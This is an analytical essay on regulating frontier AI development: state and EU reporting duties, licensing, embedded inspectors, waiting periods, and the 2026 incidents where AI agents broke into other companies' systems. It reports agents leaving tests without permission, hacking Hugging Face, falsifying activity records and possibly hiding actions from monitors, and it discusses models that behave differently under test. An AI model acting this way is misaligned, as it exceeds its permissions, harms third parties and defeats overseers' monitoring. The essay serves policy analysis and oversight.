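| March 15 | Staff start using the model to build its successor | Follow its own framework; cover the risks in its next summaries to California and New York |
| April 3 | Federal officials get access | Voluntary |
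| May 3 | Trusted American partners start using the model | Publish the California and New York reports |
| May 17 | The model goes on sale, including in Europe | Give the AI Office its model report |

The state reports are due on May 3 because SB 53 counts a model as deployed once any third party can use it, unless that access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. The developer may have up to 15 more business days to file the full European report if it acts in good faith and files an interim version.

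The developer has a lot to write and test in these 161 days, but no official has to approve anything. The only outside review with a waiting period is the federal one, and the developer can decline it, though it might not want to after last June. To also offer the model to the public in China, it would have to wait for the regulator there.

On June 14, the developer discovers that the model, while working on an internal task, stole a password and broke into another company's servers. Nobody was hurt. The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so the developer should notify the AI Office by June 19. But the Act's definition of a serious incident is narrower, which could give the developer an excuse to delay.

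In California, the break-in alone would probably not have to be reported. If the model also hid its actions from the company's monitors, the developer would have to decide whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk and, if so, report it by June 29. If the incident also meets New York's definition and the developer determines this on the first day, it must report there by June 17. The same event could therefore require an urgent report in one place and none in another.

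If the developer cancels the release and keeps the model for building successors, the state reports never fall due, because nobody outside the company uses the model. The Chinese rules don't apply either, and lawyers can dispute whether the European ones do. That leaves only the company's own framework and the confidential summaries. Up to three months could pass before Californian officials learn anything about the model's internal use, a long time at the pace METR has measured. This route has the fewest legal obstacles, and it is the one that people who worry about recursive self-improvement fear most.

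### Publishing a plan or meeting a standard

SB 53 lets each company decide how to manage its risks. According to a California Assembly analysis, the law "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. China instead sets fixed tests and pass marks. The European Union's approach falls between the two. Developers write their own frameworks, but the AI Act separately requires them to reduce systemic risk, so the Commission can object to a framework that is too weak.

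A fixed standard treats all companies alike and is easier to enforce, but officials have to know what to test. A model could answer 2,000 questions perfectly and still break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's models did in July. Regulators could now write a test for that, but few would have thought of it in 2023.

### Regulating the model or the company

Model-based rules apply to any model that passes a threshold, while company-based rules apply to a developer because of its size, its spending or the kind of work it does. A company-based rule can cover everything dangerous that happens at the company. The European rules are mostly model-based, and the state laws combine the two approaches.

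The model-based part of SB 53 has a gap. Suppose the developer in the example uses better methods to train a second model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and this model is more capable than the first. California would not require a report on its release, because it was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, but the European rules would still cover it. A company-based rule would also avoid this problem, and it suits duties like security and whistleblower protection, which concern the whole organisation.

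But California measures a developer's size by revenue. At $2 per chip-hour, the example run would cost about $420 million, which a laboratory with rich investors and no revenue could afford. It would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to publish a framework or send summaries on internal use. It would still have to report incidents, but SB 53's fines apply only to large developers. A company that intends to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence would escape most of the law. Adding a second trigger, such as yearly spending on compute, could close this gap.

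### Acting at release or during development

Release is an attractive point for a rule because it is public and the company wants something the state can withhold. But the July break-ins happened during testing, so a rule that began at release would have come too late for them. Such a rule also gives a developer worried about the rules a reason to keep its best model in-house.

SB 53 was unusual in covering internal use, but it collects limited information. Developers submit summaries of their own assessments, and the law doesn't expressly let the emergency office inspect the model. Developers notify the European Commission earlier, sometimes before training begins, but mainly just to report that a model is coming.

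### Is transparency a good place to start?

The main argument for transparency is that officials know less about these systems than the companies do. McGinnis preferred grants to rules for this reason in 2010, and the gap in knowledge has probably grown since. Fixed rules also become outdated quickly, and the European threshold is already far below the compute used in the largest training runs. To account for this, SB 53 has a state department recommend updates to its definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

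Besides informing the public, disclosure can let employees show that a company has broken its published promises, and let the state fine the company for it. Publishing a plan hardly slows a company down, so the argument that law-abiding developers will fall behind is a weak objection to this kind of rule.

The objection is that a company may honestly report that it is doing something dangerous. For example, a company's framework could say that it would release a model even if it saw a 5% chance that the model would help someone kill thousands of people. SB 53 punishes false statements and broken promises, so a developer that published this and acted on it would apparently comply. A careful company that promises a lot also risks more penalties than a careless one that promises little, which encourages vague frameworks.

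A developer can also change its framework. It has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change, so it could weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish the new version weeks later. The change might appear sooner in the release report, but only in summary.

The fines are too small to change this. For a company that earns $10 billion a year, California's maximum fine of $1 million is about 53 minutes of revenue. The European maximum of 3% is about 11 days of revenue, which might be worth paying to beat a rival to market. The Commission can also withdraw the model, which is a more serious threat than the fine.

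Supporters of disclosure can reply that bad publicity, lawsuits and later legislation will punish a company that admits to taking such risks. That argument may hold for harms that build up slowly, but it is much less convincing for a loss of control, where the first serious failure might be permanent. Transparency was a reasonable first step when legislators knew little about frontier models, but a law that requires only disclosure lets the developer decide whether to proceed. A disclosure law should at least specify which official has to act on an alarming report, and how soon.

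## Stronger conditions: approval, resident inspectors and waiting periods

Once a developer in California or Europe has written its plans and reports, it can decide for itself that a model is safe enough and proceed without official approval. Stronger proposals would take away part of that decision. Some would require the developer to get permission or pass an outside test, while others would put inspectors in its offices or make it wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made the most detailed proposals of any company leader, in two essays published 11 weeks apart.

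### Amodei's two essays

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets that had nothing to do with their task. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in six to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

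The September essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators in each company, common limits agreed by companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so governments might have to grant exemptions for the second step. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei would use the time gained for better day-to-day operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

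The essay of November 30 outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe its five principles:

1. Companies must assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or third parties they license, must test and audit the models. If the risk is unacceptable, the authorities can block release, internal use or training.
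3. Independent evaluators get employee-like access to the company.
4. A much more capable new model must wait 60 to 90 days before it helps to improve later models, and an agency can extend the wait.
5. Companies may not train or deploy models above set levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas. Companies that obeyed the law would also stay liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

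These proposals go further than the ones Amodei made in June. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his essay from that month, called for compulsory tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The plan was based on aviation regulation and would have let the government block unsafe releases, according to ypyl (2026), in *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts*. By November, Amodei also wanted officials to be able to stop training and internal use, which would cover models that a company never releases.

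Amodei still rejects a stop because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The first reason is an argument against a pause by one country or company, but not against a worldwide halt with inspections. Zvi Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it covered everyone. Amodei's case depends mostly on the third reason, which Mowshowitz complains is asserted without explanation. The promise to stop is also hard to reconcile with the first reason. If Anthropic decided that nobody could build such systems safely, authoritarian states would still be there, and Amodei would need the kind of worldwide agreement he now calls infeasible.

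### Permission before training

A licence and a power to block have opposite defaults, though they can look alike in a draft law. A developer that needs a licence cannot start until an official agrees, while one subject to a power to block can start unless an official objects. An agency with too few staff would therefore hold up every developer if it issued licences, but none if it only had a power to block. Amodei's second principle, as reported, is a power to block. The charters in the American bill to ban superintelligence are licences.

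A developer would usually support its application with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Before training there is no model to test, so the case has to rest on results from smaller models, the planned data and methods, the security of the site, and the points at which the developer will stop and check.

For a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP that lasts 87 days, officials could approve the first 10^26 FLOP, which the developer would reach on day 29, and require tests of the partly trained model before approving the rest. If the model turned out far more capable than the developer had forecast, officials could refuse to approve the rest, because the developer evidently did not understand what it was building.

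METR suggested a version of this idea in its 2025 comments on the US government's AI action plan. It proposed preparing to require outside oversight of plans above some threshold of scale, and tighter security above some threshold of capability.

### Inspectors in the building

Outside tests examine a finished or nearly finished model, while an embedded evaluator can also examine how the company made it. Amodei wants evaluators to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it describes, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. An evaluator would have a desk and a login, read internal risk assessments, examine training methods, investigate incidents and publish the findings, with limited exceptions for security and confidentiality.

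The argument for this is that a company decides what goes into its own reports. Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as an admission that a long report may be incomplete.

Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has let in staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture. OpenAI also promised to host evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. A statute could help by listing the systems evaluators may enter and making it a crime for them to leak what is there. It should also specify who pays evaluators and who can dismiss them, since a company that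 can end the arrangement has some power over the findings.

This kind of inspection is well suited to checking how securely developers store model weights. Anthropic now trains and runs its most sensitive models on restricted clusters. A law could require every developer to do the same, and inspectors could test the security by hiring hackers to try to steal a harmless file from the cluster. Every other condition depends on this security, because someone who steals the weights is not bound by the developer's commitments.

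### What a waiting period does to the pace

Anthropic is trying a shorter version of the waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Staff can use the model for safety and security work as soon as the company clears it for internal use. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

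Suppose that a developer produces a new generation every 120 days, and that a wait simply adds to this. A 90-day wait makes the cycle 210 days, so the yearly number falls from 3.0 to 1.7. But that overstates the effect, because research doesn't stop during the wait. People carry on, and so does the previous model. If f is the speed of research with the older model as a share of its speed with the new one, and w is the wait in days, then:

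cycle = 120 + (1 − f) × w

If f is 0.8, the older model does 72 days' worth of work during a 90-day wait, and the whole cycle takes 138 days.

| Wait | Generations a year if simply added | If the older model works at 80% of the speed | Most times a year that a model can help build a successor that helps build the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | No limit |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 3.0 | 26 |
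| 60 days | 2.0 | 2.8 | 6 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 2.6 | 4 |

On the more realistic assumption, the 14-day wait reduces today's pace by almost nothing, and even a 90-day wait reduces it by only about an eighth. A company would also spend some of the wait on testing it had to do anyway.

The better argument for the rule is in the last column. If automated research cut the cycle from 120 days to a week, a chain of models that each helped to build the next could include 52 models in a year. A 90-day wait would allow four. The rule would limit future acceleration more than it would slow the current pace, which fits Amodei's aim, quoted in The Straits Times, of stopping the process from "accelerating out of control". However, it would limit only the number of models in the chain, and each could still be a large advance on the one before.

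A drafter would have to close at least two loopholes. The waiting period would apply only to a model with "significantly" greater capabilities, so a company could avoid it by advancing in small steps. Ten gains of 5% compound to 63%, though each might look insignificant. To prevent this, the rule could measure the gain since the last model that went through a full waiting period. The exemption for safety work is harder to police, because a better method for training a model to follow instructions may also make it more useful. Embedded evaluators would have to read the records of what the new model was doing.

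### Tying capability to safety

Under Amodei's fifth principle, a law could either limit the computing power that companies use for AI research or stop them from training and deploying more capable models until their safeguards improve. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to both but more "enthusiastic" about the second because it rewards a company for making its models safer. A federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause was warranted.

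OpenAI published its own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because they think even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control if it were too far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

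The company would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number, and a low score is hard to fake on text the model has never seen. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A cap on training compute would miss similar gains.

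Amodei would have the law decide when a company may proceed, whereas OpenAI's plan relies on standards that the companies agree among themselves. The plan provides no one to check compliance and no penalty for a company that breaks the rules. OpenAI complains that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals do the same, which is a good argument for putting the standards in a statute.

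Google and xAI have committed to much less. In September, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the direction was right and "the details need working through", according to The Indian Express. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that his reply included no policy.

### What the employees asked for

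Before either essay was published, staff at the frontier companies had asked for the option to slow down. On July 28, 2026, 1,324 employees, including Amodei and Pachocki, released a signed open letter, according to Simon Willison. They argued that competitive pressure is too strong for any company or country to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

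The signatories are asking for tools, not for a slowdown now, and they may disagree about what they would use the tools for. Dean Ball, who signed, wrote in a comment included in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today’s rate". On that reading, pacing means avoiding a sudden explosion in AI progress, which most people who want a ban would not consider restraint.

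Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, read the letter as claiming that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that the ability to slow it down is a good response. They consider all three claims uncertain. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), they and their colleagues therefore list 23 measures that should do little harm if the danger proves exaggerated. Some would move computing power and talent from building new models to using existing ones, and others would speed up research on making automated research safer, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 468*.

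The Institute for Progress proposes a rule that would justify a slowdown if companies substantially automated their research and this created serious risks. This is easier to defend to sceptics than an immediate wait, since it delays nothing if the condition is never met. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) takes a similar approach with two thresholds for automated research, but recommends measures for companies to adopt before they reach each one. That timing seems wiser, because legislatures rarely act within 120 days, and one that waits for proof that research is automated may have to act within a single generation of models.

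The AI Futures Project claims that the American government could require companies to pace development today, with little preparation and without waiting for new tools. A reader objected that no existing statute gives any agency that power. The reader is probably right, given how weak the legal basis was for last summer's restrictions on Anthropic's models. But Congress could grant that power without new technology.

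### How other industries use these conditions

American regulators already use most of these conditions in other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors and keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each new type of airliner before it carries passengers. Examiners from the Federal Reserve and other agencies work full time on the largest banks. Amodei cites this arrangement as a precedent for embedded evaluators.

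Aviation has mature safety cases and AI does not, because engineers know how often aircraft parts fail. The FAA expects an aircraft system to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test that directly. If a system runs n times without failing, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n, so a direct test would take about three billion hours of flying without a failure. Engineers instead estimate the failure rate from the known failure rates of parts and the number of backups. A frontier model has no parts with known failure rates, so its developer has to rely on trials. Showing with the same confidence that a model does something disastrous in fewer than one task in a million would take about three million trials without a disaster, and the trials would have to resemble real use closely enough that the model did not behave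 differently in them.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment, proposed a practical response to this gap in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He argued that AI risk management could take decades to mature through research alone, so companies should adopt rough commitments early and keep revising them, much as they release early versions of products. Lawmakers could encourage this instead of choosing between detailed rules and doing nothing. This is a sensible way to learn, but it works less well for a hazard where the first failure may be too severe to recover from. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes another drawback of voluntary rules that companies can revise. It presents Anthropic's softer new policy as more honest than promises the company would not keep, but raises the concern that competitors would use it as an excuse to weaken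 their own policies.

Inspection has failed in both aviation and banking, for different reasons. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and FAA officials did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes and 346 deaths. Supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank did find problems, but the Federal Reserve had not forced the bank to fix them, and 31 supervisory warnings were still unresolved when it failed in 2023. An AI law could repeat either mistake, by letting developers evaluate their own systems or by giving outside evaluators access without requiring anyone to act on what they find.

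The closest precedent for safety thresholds is probably the regulation of recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1974, leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend some experiments until they understood the risks. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that required stricter containment for experiments judged more dangerous and prohibited a few kinds. Officials later relaxed the guidelines as experience showed that the risks were lower than people had feared. The guidelines bound only institutions that took federal money, and biologists were not competing for a market worth trillions of dollars. Still, the case shows that regulators can loosen strict conditions in response to evidence, which is what both Amodei and OpenAI say they want.

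### When a condition becomes a ban

Some of those experiments were, in effect, prohibited until someone could make a safety case for them, which nobody yet could. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for treating a whole class of AI the same way. The paper calls these systems long-term planning agents, meaning AI systems that learn by trial and error to pursue goals over long periods.

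Cohen and colleagues argue that testing cannot establish that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind is safe. The agent might recognise a test and behave well until it is over, so an inspector would learn very little from a pass. Giving the agent a real opportunity to do harm would avoid this problem, but would make the test itself dangerous. They conclude that governments should not let anyone build such agents and should control the resources needed to build them. A rule requiring proof of safety by testing would therefore ban these systems.

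The July break-in at Hugging Face, which began as a test, makes the second half of the dilemma look less theoretical than it did in 2024. The first half assumes that inspectors can judge a model only by its behaviour. If researchers could reliably read a model's intentions from its inner workings, a developer might be able to meet the condition, and the ban would then end without any change in the law. The ban therefore differs from a permanent prohibition, even though nobody could build the system in the meantime.

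Some proposed bans also overlap with conditional approval. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition until there is a scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, which amounts to a licence with two very demanding conditions. Sanders and Casar's bill would replace its pause with charters once the rules exist, but has no such provision for ending its ban on superintelligence. Amodei's fifth principle would stop all frontier training if no company could meet the standard. People who want a ban and people who want conditions therefore disagree partly about how hard the conditions should be to meet, and who has to prove what.

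Someone reading a draft law should therefore ask what evidence would satisfy each condition, and whether any developer can produce it with known methods. If none can, the law is a ban until one can. It also has a ban's main weakness, which is that an American law doesn't stop companies in other countries. Vinge's argument about rivals doesn't apply to a mild condition, because it is easy to obey, but the stricter the condition, the more important it is that other countries adopt it too.

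A government does not have to decide straight away whether to steer AI development or halt it. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* that both need largely the same monitoring. Registers of chips, notice of large training runs and inspectors inside the companies would support a 60-day wait this year and a complete stop later, so people who disagree about the stop can still agree on these measures.

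### Is it strong enough?

Casar responded to Amodei's November essay the day it appeared, saying that laws are better than blog posts and that AI too powerful for humans to control should be illegal. Common Dreams (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the proposed waits "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. The arithmetic supports Yoon, since a 60-day wait would allow a chain of six generations a year, twice the pace in the example above. The wait would be longer only if an agency decided to extend it.

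Mowshowitz supports most of the plan but doubts that it would have much effect. The large companies already test their models and hire outsiders to do so, but it is unclear what happens when a test goes badly. He sees the same problem with compulsory risk reports, which a developer could write merely to comply with the law. As evidence, he says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept a separate one for its real decisions.

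Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project make a deeper objection. They argue that judging models case by case is bound to fail because nobody knows how to determine reliably how dangerous a model will become, and that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". If Westover and Sheffield are right, a power to block models is nearly useless, because the regulator never has enough evidence to use it. A licensing requirement would work better, because the regulator could refuse a licence when the danger is uncertain. Regulators under commercial and political pressure might approve the models anyway, as Westover and Sheffield fear, but legislators can at least write into the statute that doubt means refusal.

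### Who would benefit?

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI agrees with much of the November essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for its proposals. He told readers to judge the company by its lobbying. The only federal bill Anthropic had promoted was an industry draft from October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now says that passing the five principles will be one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests a fair test, in which somebody writes the strong bill that the essay describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports it.

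Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects from the opposite side. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argues that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who would control the kill switch. He also argues that rules suited to companies with many lawyers let incumbents write the rules and keep new competitors out.

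How far this is true depends on the condition. Licences and audits tend to protect incumbents, because they have fixed costs that a rich company can absorb and a newcomer may not. A waiting period is less likely to protect them, because it falls on whoever has just trained the most capable model, and a follower that is catching up might not have to wait at all. Restricting the law to companies at the frontier would spare most small firms, and keeping liability and stricter state laws would make it harder for the industry to get everything it wants by capturing a single federal agency. Even then, there is a danger that the companies will draft the technical standards, since they employ most of the people who understand them.

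### Would it help rivals?

Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are a few months apart and six to 12 months ahead of China's. A waiting period that binds every American company leaves their order roughly unchanged, which is why he wants a law and not just promises. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* had earlier proposed voluntary speed limits, with an exemption for any company that would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. When several companies are racing, each could probably identify such a competitor.

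If a 90-day wait simply added to a 120-day cycle, American companies would move at 57% of their previous pace. They would lose roughly five months of progress a year to a Chinese rival that kept up the old pace, which would erase a six-month lead in about 14 months and a 12-month lead in about 28. If companies could use the older model to continue research at 80% of normal speed during the wait, they would lose about a month and a half a year, and a six-month lead would last nearly four years.

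The second estimate is more realistic while people still do much of the research. It also assumes that Chinese companies could match the old American pace, although they have fewer advanced chips and some of them learn from American models. Amodei would tighten export controls and act against model theft to keep Chinese companies behind, and Mowshowitz agrees that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Once models do nearly all the work, however, an unrestrained rival could go through many generations of models during a single American wait. Observing the waiting period alone would therefore set American developers back most when the wait was also most useful.

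## Judging whether development rules change what is built

A rule that reduces American developers' lead is worth having only if it changes what they build or how they build it. Filing the required paperwork doesn't prove such a change, because a company can file every report on time and still train exactly the model it had planned.

### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence would be a decision that a developer changed because of a rule, such as postponing a training run, adding a safeguard or holding back a model. The more the developer gives up, the more convincing the evidence. Publishing a framework takes a few employees a few weeks, but a company would not give up two months in a close race without a reason. It would also count in a rule's favour if developers found problems earlier, such as during training instead of after a break-in.

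The ultimate goal is fewer and milder incidents, but the number of reported incidents can be misleading. Suppose developers have 40 incidents in a year but notice only a quarter of them, so they report ten. A new rule then makes them search properly. The next year they have 30 incidents, notice 80% and report 24. The official count has more than doubled even though the rule worked and there were fewer incidents.

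It is harder still to know what companies would have done without the rule. Medical researchers can compare patients who get a drug with patients who don't, but there are only a few frontier developers, and the same laws cover most of them. Other events also make a law's effect hard to separate. Within nine months in 2026, California's SB 53 took effect, AI agents broke into other companies' systems, the European Commission gained enforcement powers and company leaders called for pacing AI development. Companies also prepare for laws before they take effect, and sometimes behave well to head off stricter ones. Developers choose which side of a compute threshold to be on, which limits what can be learned by comparing models just above it with models just below.

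### The break-ins of 2026

The incidents disclosed from July onwards are the best available test, because rules were already in force when they happened.

The Hugging Face break-in began with a model that OpenAI never meant to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training first left messages for one another on May 12 and reached the internet on May 26, both without permission. One team noticed some of this in late May. The managers who handled an outage in early July did not understand its significance, so they fixed the immediate faults and restarted the tests. By July 11, agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. An OpenAI security alert went off on July 19, and the company announced its part in the attack on July 21.

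OpenAI already had software that monitors its models' written reasoning, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is fairly encouraging for development rules, because a law can require monitoring of every internal test and an inspector can check that the monitoring is running.

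Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Inspectors would depend on records of what agents did, and in roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified parts of those records, though only on a small scale.

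OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the earlier events in training and the company's own response. OpenAI could also remove confidential information. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that it made some judgement calls in drafting partly because it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about that.

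Anthropic searched its own records because of OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and by the next day had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. The first two victims it reached had noticed nothing. A fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports the size of the search needed to find all four.

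Meta and Google had similar cases, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*:

| Company | Stage of development | When | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training, then hacking tests | May to July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents |
| Anthropic | Hacking tests run with an outside firm, Irregular | From January | The company's own review, after OpenAI's disclosure |
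| Meta | Hacking tests by Irregular | Announced August 5 | Meta disclosed it |
| Google | Hacking tests | May, announced September 18 | Google disclosed it after a newspaper asked |

No regulator discovered any of these incidents. Most usefully, another company's announcement prompted Anthropic to look, and within two days it found what it had missed for three months. This supports rules requiring companies to share incident reports quickly. It is weaker evidence for the reporting laws already in force, since OpenAI disclosed its incident publicly only after the victim had.

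SB 53 applied throughout, but its narrow definition of an incident leaves out most break-ins that injure nobody. It makes an exception for models that deceive their developers, which might cover OpenAI's case, given METR's finding about falsified records. The European duties also applied, though the Commission could not yet enforce them. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

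Incident counts are a poor basis for comparing the companies. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six runs, or about one in 23,500. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found unauthorised actions in ten of its own 122 runs, or 8%, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. The institute tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic's model took 17 of the 19 actions. The institute had deliberately given that model internet access, so the two rates measure different things. To produce usable statistics, a law has to define an incident and require companies to report how many runs they searched.

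The British case and the two involving Irregular also show a risk of compulsory outside testing. Testers often need a version of the model without its usual safeguards, so every additional tester is another place from which it might escape. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what the company now asks of its partners, including real-time monitoring, a check before each test that the environment is sealed, and confirmation that the task can be solved. The last item matters because OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. A testing law should set standards like these for testers as well as developers.

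### Does European law cover a test?

The European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December but may wait until January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, the Commission has only asked questions and is assessing the answers.

The companies' most obvious defence is the AI Act's research exemption. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how that limit applies when a model escapes from a closed test. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" in such a case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain its interpretation and says the law would need updating if the exemption turned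 out to cover such escapes.

The Commission has given more than one answer. In September it told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market. In October an official said the rules would not apply during testing but would once a model left the test and affected the European market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

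The October answer would let the Commission act on the Hugging Face case, but it is a poor rule for preventing the next one. If the duties begin only when a model escapes, they require nothing of a laboratory beforehand, however careless it is. Outcome definitions have the same weakness. Bloomberg's sources describe a more useful theory, which treats the break-ins as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That theory would make a developer answerable for how it ran the test, but it is harder to reconcile with the text of the exemption.

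The Commission may be able to pursue OpenAI without settling whether the Act covers a model that a company never releases. OpenAI had already given GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack, to selected partners in June. If that counts as being on the European market, the research exemption would not protect OpenAI's use of that model. A decision on those grounds would leave open the more important question of unreleased models.

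The Commission can act only on what it knows, whatever the law covers. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in November that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A duty to report incidents is therefore of little use unless companies must also monitor their agents. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the AI Office began enforcement with only 36 people.

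### What the measurements of compliance show

Most measurements of compliance cover what companies publish, which is easier to grade than what they do. For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, independent experts grade developers on their public documents and survey answers. The December 2025 edition, which covered eight companies and 35 indicators, is a useful baseline because it came out just before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got above a D for its plans to keep control of much more capable systems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both improved slightly since the July edition, before any American state's frontier law was in force, so a better grade in 2026 would not by itself show that the laws were working.

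*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on the promises they had made to the Biden administration. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. On securing model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company with strong but undisclosed security would score badly. Even so, the spread of scores suggests that companies keep unenforced promises mainly when they already want to.

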